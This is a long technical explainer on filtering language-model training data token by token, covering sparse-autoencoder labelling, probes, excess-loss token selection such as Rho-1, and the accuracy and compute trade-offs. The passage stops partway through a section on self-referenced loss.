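# Labelling and filtering training tokens with a model's internal signals: methods, benefits and costs

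## What it means to filter training data token by token

Token-level data filtering controls what a language model learns by deciding, for each token in its training text, whether the model should learn from it. A token is usually a word or part of a word. A developer might want a model that can assist with biology research but cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, or one that is trained on millions of web pages but cannot recite the phone numbers on them. Developers usually pursue such aims by removing whole documents, whereas token-level filtering keeps most of each document and acts only on the relevant tokens. To find those tokens among trillions, developers can use the numbers a model computes as it processes text, or how well it predicts each token. A labeller is the model or program that turns these internal signals into a label or score for every token.

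### How a language model learns from text

Before training starts, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257. Common words have a token of their own, and the tokeniser assembles rare words from shorter pieces. The model then works through the text from left to right, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write it as

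$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adds up the losses over all $T$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell_i(\theta),$$

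and changes the parameters in small steps that lower this sum.

The total loss is a sum over tokens, so a developer can change one token's contribution to a training step without changing the others. They can do this by multiplying each token's loss by a weight $w_i$ and minimising $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$ instead. A weight of 1 keeps the token's full contribution, a weight of 0 removes it, and a weight in between reduces it.

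The weight controls only part of a token's effect on training. Yuan and colleagues point out that each token is first a target, which the model learns to predict, and then context, which the model uses to predict what follows. A token's own loss covers only its role as a target. If a developer sets that loss to zero, the token stays in the text and still shapes later predictions. To keep the model from ever seeing the token, the developer has to remove it from the text.

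### Activations, features and probes

Between reading a token and predicting the next one, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, each of which produced 1,600 of these numbers per token. Activations depend on both the token and the surrounding text, which makes them more useful than a list of banned words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of "virus", which can belong to virology or computer security depending on the sentence.

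Researchers look for features, patterns across many activations that appear when the text has some property, because a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of thousands. Another language model can write plain descriptions of many of these features. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, one feature responds to references to health and medicine, and another to research data about a single drug, Galafold.

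A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one. A linear probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the token if the total passes a threshold. The developer fits the weights on tokens whose labels are already known.

Features, probe scores and per-token losses are internal signals, but a model's written answer to the question "Is this passage about medicine?" is not one, even if it leads to the same label.

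### Why a document is a coarse unit

Large open training pipelines still select data mainly by document. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source project Marin prepared the data for its most recent large run, starting from 18.71 billion documents with 25.25 trillion tokens. The pipeline deletes 2.33 billion duplicate documents. It also deletes any document that shares an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that the model does not train on test answers. A classifier and an embedding model then sort the remaining documents into five quality bands and 40 topics, and Marin uses more than a thousand small training runs to help decide how often to sample from each of the 200 resulting buckets. Deleting whole documents is sensible for duplicates but imprecise for benchmark answers, because 13 matching words are enough to remove a document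 of any length.

Knowledge of a subject can be contained in even smaller fragments. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text after deliberately removing pages that were not in English, and were surprised to find that it could still translate some French. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the training text, about one part in four thousand and roughly 500 times less than other researchers typically used to learn translation from unpaired text. The paper's examples are snippets inside English pages, such as one in which a speaker says "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then translates it.

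GPT-2 translated French poorly. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, it reached 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations reached 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than substituting words one by one with an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score to the model's strong English. The evidence is also circumstantial, since it comes from one trained model and a search of its data. Still, the developers had already filtered this corpus page by page to remove French, and the model learned some French from what the filter missed. To remove the rest by deleting whole pages, they would have had to discard English pages that each contained only a sentence of French.

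More direct evidence comes from tracing a model's behaviour back to its training text. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how adding a given passage to the training data would change a model's output, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They then split each passage's influence among its tokens, and could see where a single phrase or sentence accounted for it. For a test prompt about the first President of the United States, one passage that influenced the answer "George Washington" discusses Thanksgiving proclamations. The influence often falls on the token just before "George", where the model had to predict the name.

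That offset makes it risky to turn influence scores directly into labels. The score belongs to the position where the model makes the prediction, one token before the word a reader would pick out. It also mixes in information from the rest of the passage, because the activations at one token reflect the tokens before it. Grosse and colleagues found the heatmaps useful for locating the part of a text that mattered, but could learn little from whether an individual token's influence was positive or negative.

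In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging scores over a whole document weakens attribution. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from, and tested whether influence-style scores could identify those documents. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and many decoys, averaging the scores of all the tokens in a document identified 1% of the correct documents. Averaging only the ten highest scores identified 30%. The remaining problem was the loss, which gives almost no signal for tokens that the model already predicts confidently, even when those tokens state the fact. With a loss that corrects for this, averaging the top ten scores identified every correct document.

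The evidence is more concentrated in some texts than in others. In a second task, where the invented facts were rules for sorting objects, keeping more tokens per document gave the best results. On an external benchmark of real facts, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the outcome by at most six percentage points, and sometimes made it worse.

### Two kinds of unwanted recall

Developers usually filter training data to stop a model from using unwanted knowledge or from reproducing its training text word for word. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that make a trained model forget, measures the two separately. It tests reproduction by giving the model the opening of a text and scoring how closely the continuation matches the original, and it tests knowledge by scoring the model's answers to questions about the text. A model that has forgotten a medical record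 should neither recite the record nor answer questions about the patient. *EvoMU* (2026) still reports both scores.

In one part of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues want the model to forget the Harry Potter novels but retain a fan encyclopedia about them. A model could pass the recitation test there and still know a good deal about the plot.

They also need labels on different tokens. If the aim is to keep out knowledge of medicine, medicine is the forget domain, everything else is the retain domain, and the labeller looks for medical tokens. Word-for-word reproduction, however, can involve text on any subject. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, count a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first $k$ tokens and always choosing the most probable next one, produces the rest exactly. They give the example "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any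 competent model predicts "is" after "phone number", but only a model that has trained on the sentence gives the digits a high probability. Comparing it with a model that has seen less of the text therefore picks out the digits rather than the grammar.

Zhang and colleagues measure this extra probability on a logarithmic scale. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of it. A high score at one position does not prove memorisation, because the model may have learned something useful there that the comparison model lacks.

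### Catch rate, precision and F1

Two numbers describe how good a labeller is. Its catch rate, called recall in the literature, is the share of truly unwanted tokens that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged tokens that are truly unwanted.

Take a page of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them unwanted. A labeller flags 120 tokens, and 80 of those are among the 100. Its catch rate is 80/100, or 80%, and its precision is 80/120, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two into one figure that is high only if both are high:

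$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}} \approx 0.73.$$

Deleting the whole page would catch all 100 unwanted tokens at a precision of 10%, for an F1 of 0.18.

Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted material is. The labeller in the example wrongly flags 40 of 900 harmless tokens, or 4.4%. At the same rates, on a page with only 10 unwanted tokens, it would flag 8 of them along with 44 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 15%. Most labellers produce a score and flag tokens above a threshold, so a developer can lower the threshold to catch more unwanted tokens, but more harmless ones will be flagged too.

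Rathi and Radford's labeller for medical text reached an F1 of 0.894 on tokens, and a similar one for whole documents reached 0.941. Removing a correctly flagged document can also remove hundreds of harmless tokens, which the document score doesn't count, so the higher score doesn't make documents the better unit to filter. The reference labels for tokens came from a sparse autoencoder's features rather than from human judges. Rathi and Radford describe these labels as noisy, so a perfect score would partly mean reproducing their errors.

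### Which model supplies the signal

The model that supplies an internal signal affects both the signal's quality and the compute needed to produce it. One option is a separate annotator that is stronger than the model labelling most of the text. Rathi and Radford used features from Gemma 2 9B to label a sample of text. Running this nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the sample to train a probe on a small model of 224 million parameters, which labelled the rest.

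A helper model can also supply losses for scoring tokens. *ssToken* (2025) summarises one such method, Rho-1, in which developers train a base model further on high-quality text and use the result as a reference model. They then score each token by its excess loss, which is how much worse another model predicts the token than the reference model does.

The remaining option is to take the signal from the model being trained. Gradient routing, which tries to confine a capability to one part of the network from the start, relies on the model's own representations in this way. Rathi and Radford note that it may tolerate poor labels, since the model could in principle generalize from a few weak ones by itself. *Token Cleaning* (2025), which selects tokens for fine-tuning, compares a version with a fixed scoring model to a "self-evolving" version, in which the model from one round helps score the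 tokens for the next.

*Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the trade-off between scoring tokens with a fixed outside model and scoring them with the model being trained. It studies a related kind of training, in which a model fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The outside model's scores never change, so they may become less informative as the new model improves. The new model's scores reflect its progress, but they are useless at the start because an untrained model's probabilities are uninformative. The paper's solution is to start with the outside model and switch to the new one later. Most published work on token filtering uses an outside model throughout, either a stronger annotator or a small helper.

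## Labelling tokens from a model's internal features

A developer needs tokens with known labels to train a labeller. These are harder to get than labelled documents, which a language model can produce by classifying each page as medical or not, for example. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, whose features have plain-language descriptions. A program can flag a token as medical if enough of the features active at that token have medical descriptions.

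They wanted a model that knows little medicine but still knows biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary, which makes the labelling difficult.

### Turning activations into features

The autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, a public collection built for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define each autoencoder by two functions. Given a token's activations $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

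$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ has one entry per feature, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is an attempt to rebuild the activations from those features. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_0,$$

where the last term counts the features that are not zero. Because of this penalty, the autoencoder has to account for each token with only a few features.

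The function $\sigma$ applies a separate threshold to each feature. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to exactly zero. Most features are therefore zero at most tokens, and any positive value, however small, means that the feature exceeded its threshold. One of the labelling rules depends on this.

Rathi and Radford used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 features (a "16k width") at layer 31 (counting from zero) of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. They found that later layers gave better features for labelling, and suspect that the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there.

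### Choosing 600 medical features

An autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To describe one, a program collects passages that activate it and prompts a language model to identify what they have in common. Rathi and Radford used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write the descriptions, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from each description whether the feature was related to medical science. They also scored the descriptions automatically for quality and discarded every feature that scored below 0.9. This left 600 features, under 4% of the total.

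Describing the features is cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one language model and $8,500 with another. At those rates, 16,384 descriptions would cost less than $100.

The yes-or-no question also defines "medical". Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. It includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and healthcare policy. A developer who wants to keep out a dangerous subject has to define it in a similar way, and topics outside the definition stay in the training data even if the labeller makes no mistakes.

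### From features to flagged tokens

A program flags a token if at least two of the 600 features activate on it at least four standard deviations above their mean activations. It then flags any token next to a flagged one if at least one medical feature is positive on it, and repeats this step until no labels change.

The four-deviation threshold removes faint activity, and it is stricter for broad features than for narrow ones. Suppose a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on at a share $p$ of all tokens. If the mean and standard deviation cover all tokens, its "on" value lies

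$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. For a feature that is on at 1% of tokens, that is about 10. For one that is on at more than one token in 17, it is below four, so the feature could never count. Real features vary in strength, so a broad one can still pass where it is unusually strong.

Rathi and Radford require two features because one is unreliable evidence that a token is medical. A general feature for health and medicine can also be active on biochemistry, which they want to keep. Some of the automatic descriptions are also poor, and if one feature were enough, one wrong description could mislabel every token that strongly activates that feature. Requiring a second feature misses few medical tokens, because autoencoders often split one subject across several overlapping features.

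The labels spread to adjacent tokens to flag phrases as well as keywords. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is distinctively medical, but the instruction is the whole phrase.

The table below applies the rules to an invented sentence, "Nurses clean the wound, then they eat lunch", using three invented features. "Strong" means at least four standard deviations above the mean, and "weak" means positive but below that.

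| Token | Wounds | Clinical procedures | Health in general | When the program flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | zero | zero | strong | third round of spreading |
| clean | zero | weak | zero | second round |
| the | zero | weak | zero | first round |
| wound | strong | strong | weak | at the start |
| , | weak | zero | zero | first round |
| then, they, eat, lunch | zero | zero | zero | never |

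Only "wound" has two strong features. The label spreads from there in both directions and stops at "then", where no medical feature is active. "Nurses" has one strong feature, which isn't enough by itself, but the label reaches it through "clean". In "Nurses vote on the pay offer", no token would be flagged, so "Nurses" would stay in the training data. That is correct under Rathi and Radford's definition, which doesn't count healthcare policy as medical.

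Spreading also compensates for Gemma's left-to-right processing. The model's activations at "Nurses" cannot reflect the wound mentioned later in the sentence, but spreading can still extend the label back to that token.

Rathi and Radford chose these thresholds mostly by looking at the results. The labels then needed one more conversion, because the models they trained split text into different tokens from Gemma's. If a flagged Gemma token covered only part of a new token, they flagged the whole new token, which slightly increased the amount of flagged text.

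### Errors in the feature labels

A feature can have an accurate description and still fail to activate on text that fits it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They tested a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features, built for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

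Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages known to activate it, and judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the known examples. In the same test, they judged 83% of genuine examples indistinguishable.

One known cause is that a narrow feature can replace a broad one. An autoencoder may have a feature for mathematics that stays at zero on a passage about algebra, because a separate algebra feature is active there. In medical text, this could leave a token with one strong feature where the rule requires two. A single inactive feature should seldom matter in a long medical passage, because there are 600 features and labels spread between neighbouring tokens. It matters more for a lone medical term in a page about something else, and finding such terms is the main advantage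 of token-level filtering over document filtering. Tian and colleagues also found that wider autoencoders have less reliable features on average, which favours the relatively narrow one that Rathi and Radford used.

The labels also depend on which autoencoder a developer uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. It also cites other researchers who found that the features, taken together, still capture similar information. Labels built from hundreds of features may therefore vary less than any one feature does, but Rathi and Radford used a single autoencoder, so their results don't show how much the labels would change with another.

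Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the pipeline independently in *DETER*, requiring three active features per token instead of two. On a sample of strongly medical documents, their feature labels marked 71% of tokens as medical, and the probe they trained on those labels selected 73%. The probe therefore flags about the right amount of text, although it could be choosing different tokens. In one experiment, they trained models to get worse at predicting medical text, either on flagged tokens only or on whole documents. The flagged-token version was easier to retrain on medicine, and they name noise in the token labels as a possible reason.

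Neither pair of researchers reports checking token labels against human labels. Glarou and Jaggi did check the language model that labelled their documents, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents they had labelled by hand.

### Why a smaller model labels the corpus

Rathi and Radford used Gemma and the autoencoder only on a sample of 128,000 documents, about three-quarters academic papers and one-quarter web pages. They took 8.2 million tokens from that sample, half of them medical, to train a probe that reads the activations of two much smaller models. They used this probe to label the rest of the corpus, and give cost and accuracy as their reasons.

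Running a model on one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Gemma 2 9B therefore needs about 18 billion operations per token, or 14 billion if the computation stops at layer 31. The two small models have 224 million parameters each and together need about 0.9 billion operations per token, so the probe reduces the computation needed for labelling by a factor of 15 to 20.

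A comparison with the cost of training shows how much this matters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because computing the updates costs about twice as much as making the prediction. If a labeller with $L$ parameters labels every token that a model with $N$ parameters trains on, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of labelling}}{\text{cost of training}} \approx \frac{2L}{6N} = \frac{L}{3N}.$$

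Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Labelling its training data with the full Gemma model would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute as its training run, while labelling with the small pair takes about 8% as much as that run. Training the pair adds roughly another 12%, but a developer has to do that only once and can reuse the labeller for later models.

By the same formula, labelling adds a smaller share of compute as the model being trained gets larger. For a model with 70 billion parameters, labelling every token with Gemma 2 9B would add only about 4% to the training compute. A developer at that scale could use the autoencoder directly, so the choice of labelling method would depend more on accuracy.

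Rathi and Radford cite evidence that autoencoders classify less accurately than simple linear probes on the same activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. They used validation data to pick the best method for each task, and tested whether adding autoencoder-based probes to the options improved results. With plenty of clean data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders gave no average advantage when examples were few or one class was rare, and they did no better than an ordinary linear probe when some training labels were wrong.

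Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a single task, detecting harmful requests. They found that linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of attack absent from the training data. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit its training data, while one using about 20 features could but did distinctly worse on the new attacks.

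However, autoencoder features did better in the test most similar to token labelling. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology firm Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, they trained only on synthetic messages and then tested on real ones. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes on autoencoder features caught more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and were less affected by wrong training labels. Probes on raw activations did better when all the text was in English. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the technique, but also reports that a smaller, conventionally fine-tuned model matched the autoencoder probes on one measure and beat them on another.

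Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier work, including that its task labels individual tokens while the earlier tests classified whole prompts. If so, Rathi and Radford's argument based on accuracy is weaker than their argument based on cost.

All these comparisons also depend on already having labelled examples to train a probe on. Rathi and Radford had no token labels to begin with, and used the autoencoder to create some. A linear probe, however accurate, can't do this because it needs labels to train on.

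Goodfire's results also show why a developer might use internal signals instead of asking a model which tokens to flag. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 51% on personal data when prompted for a written answer, while a probe on its activations reached 96%. Larger models gave written answers comparable in quality to the probe's labels, but cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

### Reading each token from both sides

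In the sentence "The virus had infected every laptop in the office", a left-to-right model has read only two words when it reaches "virus", which is too little context to determine whether the subject is medicine or computing. To give the labeller context from both sides, Rathi and Radford trained two separate language models, one that reads text forwards and predicts the next token, and one that reads it backwards and predicts the previous token. When the backward model reaches "virus", it has already read "laptop" and "office".

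The probe's input for each token is a single list of both models' activations, which contains 1,792 numbers for the final pair. The models don't change while the probe trains. Rathi and Radford wanted a simple probe because their training labels contain systematic errors, which a more flexible classifier might learn to reproduce.

They compared the pair with models trained to fill in hidden words, which also read in both directions. The validation tokens come from the same mixture of papers and web pages as the training data, but the test tokens come only from web pages.

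| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing fill-in model | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New fill-in model, trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Pair trained on 50% medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
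| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Over half of the improvement on the test set came from replacing the new fill-in model with the pair, even though the fill-in model had trained on about 49 billion tokens and each model in the pair on only 4.8 billion. Rathi and Radford point to earlier evidence that fill-in training leaves artefacts in a model's activations, which make the activations harder for a simple probe to use. The pair had nearly twice as many parameters in total as the fill-in model, but ModernBERT-large, which had more than three times as many as the pair, scored lowest.

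The table doesn't show how much two-sided context helps, because every model in it has that context. A forward model alone would have been the natural comparison. Training on more medical papers raised the validation score but slightly lowered the test score, possibly because only the validation set contains papers.

An F1 of 0.894 also overstates how precise the labels would be on ordinary text, because precision falls when unwanted tokens are rare. Rathi and Radford report that the labeller is 89% accurate, which is consistent with that F1 only if about half the test tokens are medical. If only a tenth were medical and the labeller was wrong on 11% of medical and non-medical tokens alike, fewer than half of the tokens it flagged would be medical.

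Labellers with higher F1 were generally better for filtering, producing models that were worse at medicine for a given loss of other knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested this by setting each labeller in the table to flag exactly 20% of the corpus and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data.

### How much label quality matters

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best probe and flipped some at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. A token ends up with the right label if the probe was right and the label did not flip, or if the probe was wrong and it did. With accuracy $a$ and flip probability $r$, the error rate is

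$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

If a labeller is 89% accurate, flipping one in ten of its labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In a series of models trained at each error rate, filtering became much less effective with the first few added errors, then weakened more slowly once the labels were already bad. So even a small improvement on the labeller's 89% accuracy would still be worthwhile.

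The experiment measures only the effect of evenly spread errors, because random flips put a share of every medical topic back into the training data. A real labeller might handle most topics well and miss one almost completely. The model would then learn different things, even if the average error rate were the same.

Labels can also be too coarse. In a more difficult domain than medicine, an autoencoder might lack the features needed to label individual tokens, so Rathi and Radford tested labels made without them. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave each token the label of its sentence or document. They then trained token probes on these labels, using the pair of 61-million-parameter models.

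When Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked web pages as medical, the autoencoder labelled only half of the tokens on those pages as medical, so many of the inherited labels must have been wrong. Even so, the probes trained on sentence or document labels agreed with the autoencoder's token labels only slightly less often than a probe trained on those token labels. Filtering with these probes was also only slightly less effective, although the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data.

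This probably works because the errors partly cancel out. A word such as "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its labels conflict and give the probe only a weak signal to flag it. "Catheter" appears almost only in medical documents, so its labels mostly agree. A developer without a good autoencoder may therefore be able to train a usable token labeller using only a language model's labels for whole documents.

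The last of these experiments tested whether a probe could learn from labels produced by much weaker probes. Rathi and Radford trained a pair of models with 13 million parameters each and fitted weak probes to them, using up to half of the labelled data. The weak probes labelled the other half, and those labels were used to train a strong probe on the final 224-million-parameter pair. When the probes labelled tokens, the strong probe was more accurate than the weak ones. When they labelled whole documents, it was consistently less accurate.

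Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference. The amount of data may partly explain it, since 128,000 documents provide 128,000 document labels but millions of token labels, and a probe can average out more errors when it has more examples. Whatever the cause, a developer with poor labels has a better chance of improving on them with a token-level probe than with a document-level one.

### Labels from another model

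These labels all come from models other than the one that trains on the filtered text. The two small models underlying the probe have the same basic design as the filtered models and were trained on similar text, but that text was unfiltered, so they learned some of the medicine that the filtered models are meant to lack.

This arrangement needs an annotator good enough to recognise the forget domain. Rathi and Radford used annotators far more capable than the models they trained, and note that such a gap will be harder to find as the trained models get larger. Public autoencoders now cover larger models too. Google's follow-up collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The most capable models are still far more capable than those with public autoencoders.

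Another drawback of relying on an outside labeller is that the probe flags tokens that are about medicine, which Rathi and Radford use as a stand-in for tokens that make a model better at medicine. The two groups only partly overlap. A passage on statistics might help a model interpret clinical trials without containing a medical word, and the probe would be unlikely to flag it.

Rathi and Radford describe using the trained model's own representations as an important direction for future work. One possibility is to filter text by its estimated influence on the model's abilities. Another is to replace filtering with an approach such as gradient routing, which confines a capability to one part of the network.

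Their results also bear on whether a model trained on filtered text could help to label its own data. Linear probes on such models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in a test with 61-million-parameter models, those trained on filtered text were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

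## Labelling tokens by comparing the losses of two models

Developers can also label tokens by comparing how well two models predict them. The labels mark the tokens worth training on, and developers ignore the rest during training. A developer building a probe for medical text must first decide to keep medicine out. Comparing two models doesn't require naming a subject to remove, so it suits looser aims, such as making a model better at mathematics.

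### Excess loss

The excess loss of a token $x_i$ is

$$\ell_\Delta(x_i) = \ell_\theta(x_i) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x_i) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})},$$

where $\theta$ is the model in training and "ref" is a reference model that the developer has already trained. A high value suggests that the token is learnable but that the model in training has not yet learned it.

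The table shows three tokens from an invented forum post, "The derivative of sin x is cos x. Posted by qz7", with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability, model in training | Probability, reference | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" (already learned) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "cos" (learnable) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.08 |
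| "qz7" (noise) | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 6.91 | 6.81 | 0.10 |

Ranking tokens by the difference between the two losses puts "cos" first. A developer who instead chose the tokens with the highest loss in the model being trained would start with the username, which other text can't help to predict. Choosing those with the lowest reference loss would put "of" first, which the model being trained can already predict.

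Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, made this argument for whole training examples, and trained their reference model on a random held-out set. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, used the same formula for single tokens, but trained their reference model on a small, curated collection of high-quality text. In both methods, a high score marks data that the model can still learn, but because *RHO-1* uses a curated reference set, its high-scoring tokens are also typical of the text the developer chose.

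### How Rho-1 selects tokens

Lin and colleagues first trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion training tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell noticeably for only 26% of these tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. Many of the tokens whose loss kept fluctuating came from gibberish, timetables or bibliographic references.

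Their method, Rho-1, has three steps. First, they train the reference model, starting from the same base model that they want to improve. For mathematics, they trained it three times over on half a billion tokens, a mixture of problems generated by GPT models and manually curated data. Second, they run the reference model over the main corpus and record its loss on every token. Third, they train the base model on that corpus, and in each batch they count only the tokens whose excess loss is in the top $k\%$:

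$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N \cdot k\%}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{k\%}(x_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $I_{k\%}(x_i)$ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. They kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters. The other tokens stay in the text as context, so this is loss masking. The reference losses never change, but the losses of the model in training do, so a token can drop out of the selection once the model has learned it.

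After one pass over 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics benchmarks with token selection and 21.6% with ordinary training. Mistral averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without. In a run on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, selection improved TinyLlama's results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 6.8%.

### Where the gain comes from

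Selection could help by removing noise, or by steering training towards the curated text, which the ordinarily trained models never saw. In another experiment, which helps separate these explanations, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on the same mathematical web pages as the main model, with no curated text. They ignored tokens that this reference model predicted badly or was uncertain about. The average on six benchmarks rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 22.6 points on the same benchmarks when they used the curated reference model. The two runs used different scoring formulas, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of the gain seems to have depended on the curated text.

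Yuan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that noise removal explains much. They trained two models on text in which they knew exactly which tokens were noisy, and masked the loss on only those tokens. One model performed the same as its counterpart trained without masking, and the other performed slightly worse. Masking probably failed to repair the damage because the noisy tokens were still in both models' context.

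Rho-1 also did less well when Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, tested it on small GPT-2 models trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues had started from already trained models. At 124 million parameters and with equal compute, Rho-1 and ordinary training both averaged 38.5% on nine benchmarks.

Bal and colleagues' own method uses no reference model. It first drops the passages, and then the tokens, on which the model in training has the lowest loss or the least uncertainty. It averaged 39.0% to 39.4%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. By the reasoning in the three-token example, selecting tokens with a high loss should favour noise. That matters less here because the method discards only 5% to 20% at each stage, mostly what the model already predicts well.

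The method needed less computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss, but it took 9.9 to 11.7 hours instead of 5.3. Current chips are built for dense, regular calculations, so skipping scattered tokens saves little time. Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as this method.

Using a small reference model to select tokens for a large one might save compute. When Lin and colleagues used TinyLlama as the reference for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, Llama 2's average mathematics score rose from 43.5% to 44.4%, far less than Mistral's gain with a reference model of its own size. They tested no model above seven billion parameters, and suggest that very large models might learn to concentrate on useful tokens without help.

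### Comparing a model with its own earlier state

A reference model costs time to train and needs curated text. Some later methods keep the reference model and update it repeatedly, as *Token Cleaning* does, while *ssToken* removes the need for one. It is a method for fine-tuning a model on example prompts and responses, and it compares the model with an earlier version of itself. Its "retrospective excess loss" is

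$$\text{REL}(x_i) = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(x_i) - \ell_\theta(x_i).$$

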